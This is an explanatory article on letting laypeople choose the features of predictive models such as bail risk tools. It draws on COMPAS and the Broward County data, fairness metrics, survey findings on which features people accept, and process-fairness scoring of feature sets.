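# Laypeople choosing the features of a predictive model: effects on accuracy, fairness and acceptance

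## Features, models and the two questions put to the public

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a person to make a forecast about them. Courts use such models to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, banks to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and benefit offices to sort claimants. Each recorded fact, such as age, income or number of earlier offences, is called a feature. A specialist usually chooses which of the available features the model may use, a step that statisticians call feature selection. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also put this choice to laypeople, meaning people with no training in statistics or machine learning and no professional expertise in the decision at hand.

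### A small model for bail

Suppose a county has records of 1,000 people whom judges released before trial. Each record gives the person's age, the number of prior offences, and whether police arrested the person again within two years. An analyst uses 500 of the records as training data to fit a logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each feature (here, age and number of prior offences) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A computer adjusts the weights until the probabilities are as close as possible to what happened to those 500 people. Suppose the resulting sum is 0.3, plus 0.2 for each prior offence, minus 0.03 for each year of age. A 22-year-old with three prior offences then has a sum of 0.24, which converts to a 56% chance of rearrest. A 45-year-old, also with three prior offences, has a sum of −0.45, which converts to a 39% chance.

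The other 500 records are held-out data. The analyst runs the finished model on them and compares its forecasts with what happened. A model can overfit, which means that it fits accidents of its training records, such as a run of reoffenders who happened to be 31, and then does worse on new people. The analyst can detect this only by testing the model on records that weren't used in training.

The county also needs a cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, the model labels the 22-year-old high risk but not the 45-year-old, and a judge sees those labels when deciding on bail. If the analyst removes age and retrains the model, the two defendants get the same forecast because they are the same on every other feature in the model.

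People can intervene in this system at two points. A judge who thinks the 22-year-old's label is wrong can set it aside after the model has made its forecast. This is called outcome control, and it changes one decision. A group of citizens can instead exercise process control by ruling that age may not enter the model, which changes the forecasts for every later defendant. Lay feature selection is a form of process control. The citizens need no knowledge of individual cases, only a view on what kinds of fact should count.

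### COMPAS and the Broward County data

Much of the research on this subject goes back to COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool developed by Northpointe, now Equivant. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods paper behind a 2016 investigation, most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail. The software uses the answers to score the risk of recidivism (reoffending), of violence and of failing to appear in court, each from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are based on 137 items, which defendants answer or staff take from criminal records. Northpointe told ProPublica that the exact calculations were proprietary.

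The questionnaire covers much more than criminal records. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed the public about ten of the questionnaire's topics, including personality, school behaviour and the safety of the defendant's neighbourhood. Their sample items include "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" and "Do you often feel left out of things?"

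None of that material is in the data that researchers can download. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request, kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to court records up to April 2016. It checked 400 random cases and found wrong matches in just under 4%. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016) could extract nine features suitable for prediction from the resulting public file: the description and degree of the current charge, the number of prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences, age, gender and race. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) added probation records from the county clerk but still could not compute any of the 12 COMPAS items on work and education or any of the 10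 on substance abuse.

A researcher who trains a model on the Broward data builds a new model, mostly from criminal history and demographics, rather than modifying COMPAS. The surveys also differ in which features they cover. Some ask about the ten questionnaire topics, which leave out age, gender and race, and others ask about the nine public features, which leave out friends, schooling and personality. Two papers can therefore both report public opinion of "COMPAS features" when their lists share at most charges and past offences.

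### Fair to use, or useful?

A layperson shown the two defendants above might object that age does not predict reoffending, or that a court should not hold a person's age against them even if it does. Researchers can test the first objection by training the model with and without age and comparing the results on held-out data, but no such test can settle the second, which is about what a court should consider. There is little doubt about the first, since Rudin and colleagues describe age as a good predictor of future crime, with the risk falling as adults get older.

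The 2016 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues shows the two coming apart. They recruited 100 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked about each of the nine public features. The survey form, which the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems put online, offered the answers "fair", "not fair" and "don't know". Age got these results:

| What the question told respondents about using age | Share who called it fair |
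|---|---|
| Nothing about its effects | 44% |
| It makes the estimate more accurate | 61% |
| It makes Black people more likely than white people to be assessed as higher risk | 32% |

The accuracy version of the question presupposed that age is predictive, but 39% of respondents still did not call its use fair. The promise of accuracy was enough to change the answer for a net 17 in every 100. Many people evidently accept usefulness as a reason to use a feature, but a large minority do not find it sufficient. Someone could also think it fair to consider the degree of the charge but doubt that it adds anything once the model has the number of prior offences.

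However, other evidence suggests that laypeople's views on accuracy and fairness are closely linked. Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, asked the two questions separately instead of building one into the other. In one version of the survey, 585 Mechanical Turk workers rated how fair it was to use each feature in one of six kinds of decision, from bail to insurance, and how far they agreed that the feature would make those decisions more accurate. In most of the six areas, respondents' views on accuracy predicted their views on fairness better than any combination of seven other properties, such as privacy or reliability. The figures for age still suggest that laypeople distinguish the two questions, since a strong link across dozens of features leaves room for a sharp split on a few. Such a split is most likely for characteristics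 that anti-discrimination law protects, such as age, sex and race.

The 44% deserves some caution because it comes from 100 online workers who may not resemble the population. Scurich and Monahan (2016), in *Evidence-based sentencing*, questioned more than 600 people, weighted their answers to represent the United States, and found more than three-quarters open to using age in setting prison sentences. But they had asked about giving older offenders shorter sentences than younger ones. That probably sounds kinder than giving younger offenders longer sentences, though the difference between the two groups is the same. The results on race are much closer. More than three-quarters of Scurich and Monahan's participants opposed its use, and only 21% of the Mechanical Turk workers thought it fair.

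If the two questions are distinct, the answers might come from different sources, as Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) propose in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They hold that people understand well whether a feature is private, relevant or a matter of choice, but are bad at foreseeing how using it will affect the outcomes. They would therefore ask the public for the moral judgement and use data to measure the effects.

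### What counts as a good model

The same 2018 paper borrows the distinction between process fairness and outcome fairness from research on justice in organisations. Process fairness concerns how a decision is made. For a predictive model, these researchers measure it as the share of people who consider every feature in the model fair to use. Outcome fairness concerns results, which analysts assess by comparing decisions or errors between groups. The paper's definition of process fairness is narrow. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 empirical studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* and noted that social scientists usually include much more in a fair procedure, such as consistency and the possibility of revoking a decision.

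A model can have a fair process and still produce unfair outcomes. Anyone who thinks age is a fair feature would consider the process fair in a model that used only age, but Rudin and colleagues found that such a model was as unfair as COMPAS by the error rates ProPublica had chosen.

ProPublica's published counts are enough to calculate most of the usual measures. ProPublica followed 7,214 defendants for two years and treated a medium or high COMPAS score as a flag. Among Black defendants, 805 of the 1,795 who were not rearrested had been flagged, as had 1,369 of the 1,901 who were rearrested. Among white defendants, 349 of the 1,488 who were not rearrested had been flagged, as had 505 of the 966 who were rearrested.

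| Measure | Calculation | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct labels ÷ everyone | 2,359 ÷ 3,696 = 63.8% | 1,644 ÷ 2,454 = 67.0% | 3.2 |
| False positive rate | flagged ÷ all not rearrested | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23.5% | 21.4 |
| False negative rate | not flagged ÷ all rearrested | 532 ÷ 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 ÷ 966 = 47.7% | 19.7 |
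| Demographic parity (holds if the gap is zero) | flagged ÷ everyone | 2,174 ÷ 3,696 = 58.8% | 854 ÷ 2,454 = 34.8% | 24.0 |
| Equal opportunity (holds if the gap is zero) | flagged ÷ all rearrested | 1,369 ÷ 1,901 = 72.0% | 505 ÷ 966 = 52.3% | 19.7 |
| Average odds difference | mean of the false positive and equal opportunity gaps | | | 20.6 |

Equal opportunity depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) formally defines it as a comparison of the groups among people whose true outcome is 1. In lending, 1 usually stands for repaying, a favorable outcome, but in the table above it stands for rearrest. An analyst who coded "safe to release" as 1 would get the 21.4-point gap from the same formula. The average odds difference avoids this problem by including both gaps, but gaps in opposite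 directions can cancel.

Two further measures apply to forecasts given as probabilities. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, with rearrest as 1 and no rearrest as 0, so lower is better. If police rearrest the 22-year-old from the small example but not the 45-year-old, the error is ((1 − 0.56)² + (0 − 0.39)²) ÷ 2, or about 0.17. Calibration means that forecasts match real frequencies, so that about 40 of every 100 people with a forecast of 40% reoffend. Calibration within groups means that this holds for each group separately. For COMPAS, whose scores are not probabilities, a rough equivalent is the share of flagged people whom police rearrested, which was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones.

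COMPAS treats the groups almost alike by that last standard, but its false positive rate is nearly twice as high for Black defendants. Northpointe rejected ProPublica's charge of bias by appealing to its own definition of fairness. "Model quality" can mean any of these quantities, and one can improve while another gets worse. When ProPublica counted only high scores as a flag, fewer people in either group were falsely flagged, but more reoffenders went unflagged. Black defendants were also now three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk, up from nearly twice as likely under the broader definition.

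A better choice of cutoff will not remove the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that any model with good calibration over the population as a whole obeys an equation:

*error imbalance + miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × (the group's share of reoffenders − its share of non-reoffenders)*

Error imbalance here is the difference in average forecast between groups among people with the same outcome, and both terms on the left are weighted sums. Among the Black and white defendants in the Broward data, Black defendants make up 66% of those whom police rearrested and 55% of the rest, so the bracket is about 0.12. A model with no features gives everyone the same forecast, the overall rearrest rate of 47%, so its error imbalance is zero. Miscalibration then accounts for the entire right-hand side: the model forecasts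 47% for both groups, whereas the true rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

Adding features that predict well lowers the mean squared error and so reduces the total. An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only shift unfairness from one term to the other. The equation does not specify which term matters more, and because the terms carry signs, unfairness to one group can offset unfairness to the other in the total. Removing a feature on moral grounds increases the total if the feature was helping the model to predict, even if it narrows the particular gap that people were concerned about.

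## How people decide whether a feature is fair to use

How much accuracy a model loses when people remove features on moral grounds depends on which features they object to. The fullest evidence on those objections comes from a 2018 survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which covered ten topics from the COMPAS questionnaire. They surveyed 196 Mechanical Turk workers with strong track records and 380 people recruited by a survey company to roughly match the US census.

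Each respondent read that judges in Broward County had started using a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail, and that the program took account of, for instance, the defendant's education and school behaviour. An example question from COMPAS followed. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that using this information was fair. The researchers counted 1 to 3 as unfair and 5 to 7 as fair. The Mechanical Turk workers answered as follows:

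| Feature | What the example question was about | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Seriousness of the charge | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | Parole violations | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | Hard drugs as a juvenile | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | Trouble paying bills | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | Ability to "sweet talk" people | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | Whether a hungry person may steal | 40% | 51% |
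| Neighbourhood safety | Crime in the area | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | Friends' arrests | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | Feeling left out | 23% | 70% |
| Education and school behaviour | High school grades | 21% | 71% |

More than half of the workers objected to five of the ten features, though none of the five is a protected attribute. They nearly all agreed only on the two features that describe the defendant's own dealings with the law. Some of the lower ratings may be reactions to the example question rather than to the feature. A person who dislikes the question about sweet-talking might accept a clinical personality test.

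The census-matched respondents ranked the features similarly but agreed with one another less. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that a more varied sample holds more varied opinions. Careless answering would also reduce agreement, and the researchers had included Mechanical Turk workers partly because such workers tend to answer at least as carefully as members of commercial survey panels.

### Eight properties that people weigh

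The researchers suspected that people decide this by making simpler judgements about the feature, and they proposed eight. Relevance, reliability and privacy come from the law of evidence. A respondent might reject school grades as irrelevant to bail, beliefs about stealing as impossible to measure with a questionnaire, or teenage drug use as private. Volition comes from luck egalitarianism, the philosophical view that people should answer for their choices but not for their bad luck. On this view, it is fairer to consider whether defendants violated parole than whether police once arrested their father, because only the first was their choice.

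The remaining four properties concern causes and effects. A feature may make people more likely to breach bail. Using it may start a vicious cycle. If courts detain people because their friends have criminal records, more people end up with records, which makes their friends look riskier. Using the feature may also lead to worse outcomes for a legally protected group. Membership of such a group may also cause the feature, as when police arrest more people from one ethnic group, so its members have more friends with arrest records.

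In a pilot survey, people who had rated a feature picked their reasons from this list. They cited relevance in 74% of responses, causation and reliability in more than 40% each, and every other property in at least 15%. Fewer than 3% of respondents gave a reason of their own.

In the main survey, respondents rated the fairness of each feature and how far they agreed with eight statements about it, one for each property. The researchers then used logistic regression, the method from the bail example, to predict from a person's eight ratings of a feature whether that person had called it fair. They trained the model on a random half of the answers and tested it on the other half. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% of the time for the census-matched respondents. Neutral answers counted as fair, and always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57% of the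 time for the workers. The model's errors were concentrated among less extreme fairness ratings, and it misjudged 36% of the ratings of 3 but only 1% of the ratings of 7.

Another regression estimated how much each property mattered, using both samples together. The last column below gives the factor by which the odds of a "fair" verdict change for each one-point rise in a person's agreement with the statement, with the other ratings held constant.

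| Property | Statement about the feature | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It is relevant to this decision | × 2.47 |
| Causes the outcome | It can cause the person to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| Reliability | Someone can assess it reliably | × 1.27 |
| Volition | The person can change it by making a choice | × 1.18 |
| Privacy | It is private | × 0.95 |
| Vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |
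| Disparity | Using it can harm groups that the law protects | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Link to group membership | Belonging to such a group can cause it | × 1.03 (not significant) |

If a respondent is equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, rating it one point higher on relevance raises the chance of "fair" to 71%, while rating it one point higher on causing a vicious cycle lowers the chance to 46%. Raising the relevance rating from 1 to 7 multiplies the odds of "fair" by more than 200, while the same increase in the rating for causing the outcome multiplies them by less than five.

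People may care more about discrimination than the last two rows suggest. The ten features included neither race nor sex, whose links to protected groups are obvious. Respondents also agreed less about these two properties than about any of the others, so many of the ratings may have been little better than guesses, which would weaken any statistical association. The regression also holds the other ratings constant. Someone who thinks that neighbourhood safety works against minorities may already have rated it as irrelevant or as the start of a vicious cycle, which leaves little for the disparity rating to explain. When the 2016 survey stated a disparity as a fact, fewer people called the use of age fair.

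### Disagreement about facts or about values

The regression uses the same weights for everyone, yet it correctly classified at least 80% of each worker's answers for more than 85% of the Mechanical Turk workers. If people weighed the properties very differently, it should have failed for many of them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore argue that people mostly reason alike but start from different beliefs about the features.

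The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0, when answers are spread evenly over the options, to 1, when everyone answers alike. On all ten features, agreement was below 0.5 for volition and the four properties related to cause and effect, and below 0.2 for the two discrimination properties. Agreement on relevance, reliability and privacy exceeded 0.5 for at least some features each. The researchers also applied their formula to property ratings that had not been used to train it, and the predicted verdicts differed from one another about as much as the real ones did. Because the formula is the same for everyone, those differences can only have come from the ratings.

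If people do weigh the same considerations in the same way, public opinion would be easier to use in choosing features. Data could show whether unstable housing causes people to breach bail, for example, and once people agreed on that, they would also agree on whether the feature is fair to use.

However, the argument holds only if respondents form their beliefs about a feature independently of whether they think it is fair, and the same people supplied both judgments. Someone who dislikes the use of school grades may call them irrelevant and unreliable to justify the dislike, and the regression would look the same. To guard against this, the researchers randomized whether the fairness question came before or after the others, and in a second pilot they asked for the property ratings without mentioning fairness. The pilot produced almost the same distribution of ratings as the main survey,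 so the fairness question evidently did not shift the ratings overall. But individual respondents could still have fitted their ratings to their views on fairness, because someone who thinks a court should not use school grades can mark them as irrelevant whether or not anyone asks about fairness.

Relevance is the most doubtful of the eight for this reason. Albach repeated the survey with 485 Mechanical Turk workers, covering six kinds of decision, and found that relevance alone often predicted people's judgments of fairness as well as all eight properties together. The same was true of the original 2018 data. "Relevant" may mean that the information helps to predict the outcome. It may also mean that a court ought to consider the information, which is almost the same as saying that its use is fair. If people read it the second way, the formula is using their answer to one question to predict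 their answer to nearly the same question.

Albach ran two more surveys to find out how people had read "relevant". In the version that asked about accuracy instead of relevance, the full set of properties predicted verdicts less well in five of the six areas, so some of the original respondents had probably read "relevant" as "fair". But the strong link between accuracy and fairness in that version suggests that many others had not. The other survey asked about neither relevance nor accuracy. Reliability and causation gained weight, but the seven remaining properties predicted the verdicts no better than they had before. Some of the 88% is therefore probably circular, though by no means all of it.

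Another test is to settle a fact and see whether people then agree. The 2016 survey in effect did this for age, because respondents were told that using it would make the estimate more accurate. Before they were told, the minority was the 44% in favour of using age. Afterwards most were in favour, and the minority was the 39% against, so opinion was still almost as divided. If people had disagreed about age mainly because they disagreed about whether it predicts reoffending, the information should have removed much more of the disagreement. Some respondents may not have believed it, and predictive value is only one of the facts at issue. Even so, the result counts against the hope that better data would lead the public to agree on which features to use.

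### The same reasoning in six kinds of decision

Bail might be a special case because most people have firm views about crime, so Albach and James Wright extended the questions to child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid, with 56 features in all. Agreement was low in almost every area. On the same scale from 0 to 1, only 10 of the 56 features scored above 0.5, half of them in lending, and 30 scored below 0.3.

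The eight properties still predicted individual verdicts well. Accuracy ranged from 78% for unemployment aid to 88% for loans, with 83% for bail. A formula trained on one kind of decision also predicted verdicts on the others, averaging about 80% accuracy. For example, one trained only on answers about hospital care was right 82% of the time in the other five areas.

Albach takes this as evidence that people reason about fairness in much the same way whatever the decision. That seems right, but the finding is weaker than it sounds because respondents rated whether a feature was relevant *to the decision in question*. The ratings used in the formula therefore already reflected the difference between a hospital and a bank. The result doesn't show that features acceptable in one area would be acceptable in another. People may judge the use of a patient's age and a borrower's age differently,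 even if they ask in both cases whether age matters to the decision.

### Who disagrees with whom

Political views explain some of the disagreement. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans on Prolific, another website for paid online studies, about eight of the features in the public Broward data. They placed themselves on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative. Fairness ratings were 0.24 points higher on the 7-point scale with each step towards the conservative end, or nearly a full point between the extremes. The gap was widest for juvenile records, at about 1.4 points for felonies and 1.6 for misdemeanours (lesser offences). Sex was the only feature for which politics made no significant difference.

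These gaps are small compared with the differences between features. For a young, very liberal respondent, the researchers' model estimates a rating of 5.7 for the description of the charge and 1.1 for race. All the political groups also ranked the features in nearly the same order. Liberals and conservatives apparently disagree about how high a feature must rank to be fair to use.

The researchers' explanation, drawn from earlier work on attitudes to poverty and crime, is that conservatives tend to hold individuals responsible for how their lives turn out, whereas liberals put more weight on social conditions. The two groups could differ in their factual beliefs, such as how far a teenager chooses to offend, or in how much they think a court should hold evidence of a bad record against someone. The survey had no questions about the eight properties, so its results can't distinguish between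 these possibilities.

People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. Ratings had no such link with jury service or work in the law. It is plausible that attending a bail hearing would matter most, since it is the experience closest to the decision, but the result could be due to chance. Only about 48 respondents had been to one, and the researchers tested ten personal characteristics against eight features, so a few of the 80 results would look significant by luck. People who attend hearings may also have differed from the rest beforehand.

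Age, race, sex and education explained little in this survey. Albach likewise found that only 21 of 4,536 possible links between a respondent's background and an answer were significant. The exception is a smaller experiment in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021). Its 75 participants rated features for recidivism and lending models from 0 to 100, and women gave an average of 53 against 65 for men. Ratings also fell as education rose. The 2022 survey had more than four times as many respondents and found neither pattern on average, so the gap between men and women may be specific to the experiment's small sample or mix of features.

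Groups can also differ in their reasons. In Albach's full sample, accuracy was the best predictor of verdicts about hospital care, but when Albach left out white respondents, whether the feature caused the outcome was a better predictor. Most online samples are largely white, so their averages can hide such differences.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expect the shared rule of thumb to depend on a society's norms, but few researchers have tested that. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) surveyed university students in Bangladesh about everyday services such as ride-sharing and beauty filters, but they studied kinds of error and the users' identity rather than which features a model may use.

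### Age, sex and race

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 Americans with bachelor's degrees which kinds of information a recidivism model should use. Criminal history got 91.5% support, age 35.5%, sex 17.5% and race 6%.

Each of the same participants had first looked at 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two people in a pair had similar criminal records, but a model had labelled one low risk and the other high risk, and the participants said whether that difference was fair. One group saw only the criminal records, while the other groups also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. The additional information made no significant difference. Participants called the unequal labels fair in 54% of cases when they saw only the criminal records, 56% when they also saw race, 54% with sex and 58%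 with age.

Of the 13 written comments that mentioned race, 11 did so only to dismiss it, while 52 of the 66 that mentioned age relied on it, most often to argue that a younger defendant could fairly receive the higher risk label. Only about a third of the participants wanted a model to use age, but many used it themselves when explaining their views on actual defendants. Because commenting was optional, the comments can't show how common this reasoning is. They do suggest that people consider different things when asked about "age" in the abstract than when asked about a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old.

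Nguyen and colleagues focus mainly on individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results. They conclude, partly on legal grounds, that age and sex, but not race, should count in judging whether two defendants are similar. Their survey supports the conclusion on race much more clearly than the one on sex.

### How the question changes the answer

Support for using age also varies with how researchers ask. It was 35.5% in that study, and 44% in the 2016 survey when the question gave no information about effects. It was 86.7% in *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning* (Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2019), where 90 Mechanical Turk workers voted on 11 possible features of a recidivism model. For each feature, the workers saw a graph of how the risk of reoffending changed with it. The number of prior charges had slightly more support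 than age, at 93.3%.

The graph is one likely reason for the high figure, since it showed the workers that age predicts reoffending. The wording of the question is probably another. The workers had to say whether a feature was likely to introduce unwanted bias and should be removed, so they kept any feature they found nothing wrong with. Nguyen and colleagues asked which features a model should use, so their participants needed a reason to include each one.

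The workers evidently wanted a feature to have some plausible connection with crime as well as a correlation in the graphs. The researchers invented two of the features, height and dominant hand, and drew graphs with a clear upward trend for taller and for left-handed defendants. Most workers rejected both, and only 13.3% voted to include dominant hand. Some felt torn about race, and one voted for it reluctantly because "the chart doesn't lie". Race lost the vote among workers who discussed the features in groups of three, but not among those who worked alone.

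The way data are displayed also affects which features people choose to include. In their 2021 experiment, van Berkel and colleagues gave some participants a scatterplot, in which each dot is one person, and others a short written summary of the same data. In the lending scenario, their estimates imply that text cut the odds of including age by more than half and roughly doubled the odds of including the size of the loan. Text also made participants more likely to include prior convictions in a recidivism model. Several people who had seen scatterplots complained that they couldn't read them, so the lower support for loan size and prior convictions, which are obviously relevant, may reflect confusion more than moral doubt. Participants were less willing to include features in the recidivism model when the display separated people who had reoffended from those who had not. The equivalent information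 about loans had no such effect.

By contrast, mentioning a computer in the question seems to make little difference. Albach had 50 workers rate 16 features. Some read about a machine learning program and others about a decision by people, and their ratings did not differ significantly. A test of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

Discussion also changes some votes. In the 2019 study, van Berkel and colleagues had the workers in groups vote in private, explain themselves in a chat, and vote again if they had disagreed. They changed their vote in 48 of 222 cases, or 22%. Sometimes a new fact changed workers' minds. One worker pointed out that drunk driving can be a felony in one state and a misdemeanour in another, and the other two turned against using the degree of the charge. Workers changed their vote 30% of the time in groups where the researchers had randomly picked a leader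 to move the discussion along, and 15% of the time in groups without one. In 35 of the 74 disputes, the group still had no consensus after the discussion and the majority was the same as before.

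## Turning individual judgements into a set of features

Building a model requires a single list of features, but a survey produces a separate percentage for each feature. In the 2016 survey, 95% of respondents accepted the use of prior offences, 65% accepted juvenile misdemeanours and 44% accepted age. These percentages don't show whether a model that uses all three is acceptable. In their 2018 paper on process and outcome fairness, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed a way to decide this and used it to choose features for two real prediction tasks.

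### Counting the people who accept everything

For any set of features, their process fairness score is:

*process fairness = people who accept every feature in the set ÷ all the people asked*

Process unfairness is 1 minus this score, or the share of people who object to at least one feature.

Suppose five people vote on three possible features of the bail model. All five accept prior offences. Persons 1, 2 and 3 accept the current charge, and persons 1 and 4 accept age.

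| Features in the model | Who accepts all of them | Process fairness | Process unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | Everyone | 1.0 | 0 |
| Prior offences and charge | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prior offences and age | 1, 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Adding a feature can never raise the score, because it may lead more people to object but can't remove the objections people already have. How much the score falls depends on which features the model already uses. Adding age to a model that uses prior offences makes persons 2, 3 and 5 object for the first time, so unfairness rises by 0.6. If the model already uses the charge, only persons 2 and 3 are new objectors, and unfairness rises by 0.4. Person 5 also dislikes age, but had already objected to the charge.

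A quantity is submodular if adding an item to a set never increases it by more after other items have been added. Process unfairness always has this property. A new feature increases it only through people who accepted all the earlier features but reject the new one, and adding other features first never increases the number of such people.

The property makes it easier to search for good sets, but it also means that someone who rejects one feature out of nine counts the same as someone who rejects all nine. Once a designer has included a feature that a group of people dislike, adding others that only the same people dislike does not lower the set's score any further.

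### Three versions of the score

The scores in the table are based on what people think of a feature before they know how it affects the forecasts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues call this feature-apriori fairness. In their other two versions, who counts as supporting a feature can depend on its measured effects.

| Version | Who counts as a supporter of a feature |
|---|---|
| Feature-apriori fairness | People who call it fair without knowing its effects |
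| Feature-accuracy fairness | If it makes the model more accurate, people who call it fair on that condition; if not, the same people as in the apriori version |
| Feature-disparity fairness | If it widens the gap in errors between groups, people who call it fair even so; if not, the same people as in the apriori version |

In every version, the score is the share of people who support all the features in the set. Suppose person 2 would accept age if it made the forecasts more accurate, and person 4 would reject it if it widened the gap in errors between Black and white defendants. If age has both effects in the data, a model with prior offences and age scores 0.4 on the apriori version, 0.6 on the accuracy version and 0.2 on the disparity version. The paper has no version for a feature that both improves accuracy and widens the gap, and the survey didn't ask about such a feature. Age may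 well be one, since it predicts reoffending and Rudin and colleagues found large error gaps in a model that used only age.

To test whether a feature has one of these effects, the researchers compared a model that used only that feature with a model that used none. They counted a change only if it exceeded 5% of the difference between the model with no features and the model with all of them. In the 2016 version, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had instead removed the feature from the set under consideration and checked what changed. With the newer test, a feature has the same supporters in every set, and the proof of submodularity depends on this.

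The newer test is cruder, though, because it tests each feature on its own. The degree of the charge may predict reoffending by itself but add nothing once the model has the number of prior offences. The test would still count as supporters the people who accept that feature only if it improves accuracy. A model with no features also has no error gap, because it treats everyone alike. Adding a single feature to it can therefore only create a gap or leave it at zero.

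### Majorities that don't add up

A simpler rule would be to hold a majority vote on each feature and use all the winners. The trouble is that the winners may have different supporters:

| Person | Juvenile record | Housing | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Votes in favour | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

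Each feature wins its vote, so all three go into the model. But nobody accepts all three, so the model's process fairness is zero. The best pair is juvenile record and drug use, which two of the five people accept.

Process fairness is the better guide if a person who objects to one feature also objects to the model as a whole. The surveys didn't test this, because respondents only judged features one at a time. Someone who mildly dislikes the use of housing might still accept a model that uses it alongside eight other features. A majority vote doesn't rely on that assumption or penalise a model for having many features, but it doesn't measure how many people would accept the resulting model.

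In practice, opinions overlap much more than in this example. Six of the nine features had majority support in the 2016 survey: prior offences, the description and degree of the charge, and the three juvenile counts. The least popular of the six had 63% support, so a model that uses all six could score at most 0.63 and, judging by the percentages alone, possibly zero.

The most accurate model in that study used six features: prior offences, two of the juvenile counts, age, sex and race. All six were acceptable to 12% of people, compared with the fewer than 1% expected if people's views on each feature had been unrelated to their views on the others. Only 21% accepted race, so more than half of the people who accepted race also accepted the other five features. This fits the later finding that liberals and conservatives rank features in much the same order but differ in how many they accept.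 If everyone ranked features in exactly the same order, the share who accepted a whole set would equal the share who accepted its least popular feature, and the paradox could not arise.

Majority votes also depend on what the voters know. When voters were told that a feature would make the estimate more accurate, age and sex also won majorities, and only race lost. When they were told of a racial disparity instead, the original six features still won, but two of the juvenile counts received only 53% and 52% of the vote.

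Neither rule lets people say how much a feature should matter. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), some participants wanted to include a feature but limit its importance, or to require that it never matter more than another feature. One participant, thinking about age and bank loans, accepted that some age groups are riskier and could understand a bank having "a little bias on that". A yes-or-no vote can record this view only as full acceptance or full rejection. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* that the process fairness score ignores how the model reaches its decisions, so a model that gives age a tiny weight scores the same as one that relies on it heavily.

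### Searching for the best set

Given the votes, an analyst can set a limit on unfairness and look for the most accurate set of features within it. Alternatively, the analyst can set a minimum accuracy and look for the least unfair set that reaches it. With *S* for the set of features and *t* for the chosen threshold, the two problems are:

*maximise accuracy(S), subject to unfairness(S) ≤ t*

*minimise unfairness(S), subject to accuracy(S) ≥ t*

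Suppose that the models from the five-person vote have the following accuracies, which are invented:

| Features in the model | Process unfairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 0 | 63% |
| Prior offences and charge | 0.4 | 64% |
| Prior offences and age | 0.6 | 67% |
| All three | 0.8 | 68% |

The best choice is prior offences and the charge with an unfairness limit of 0.4, and prior offences and age with a limit of 0.6. The charge is left out under the more lenient limit because keeping it alongside age would raise unfairness to 0.8. For the same reason, an analyst who requires 65% accuracy gets prior offences and age.

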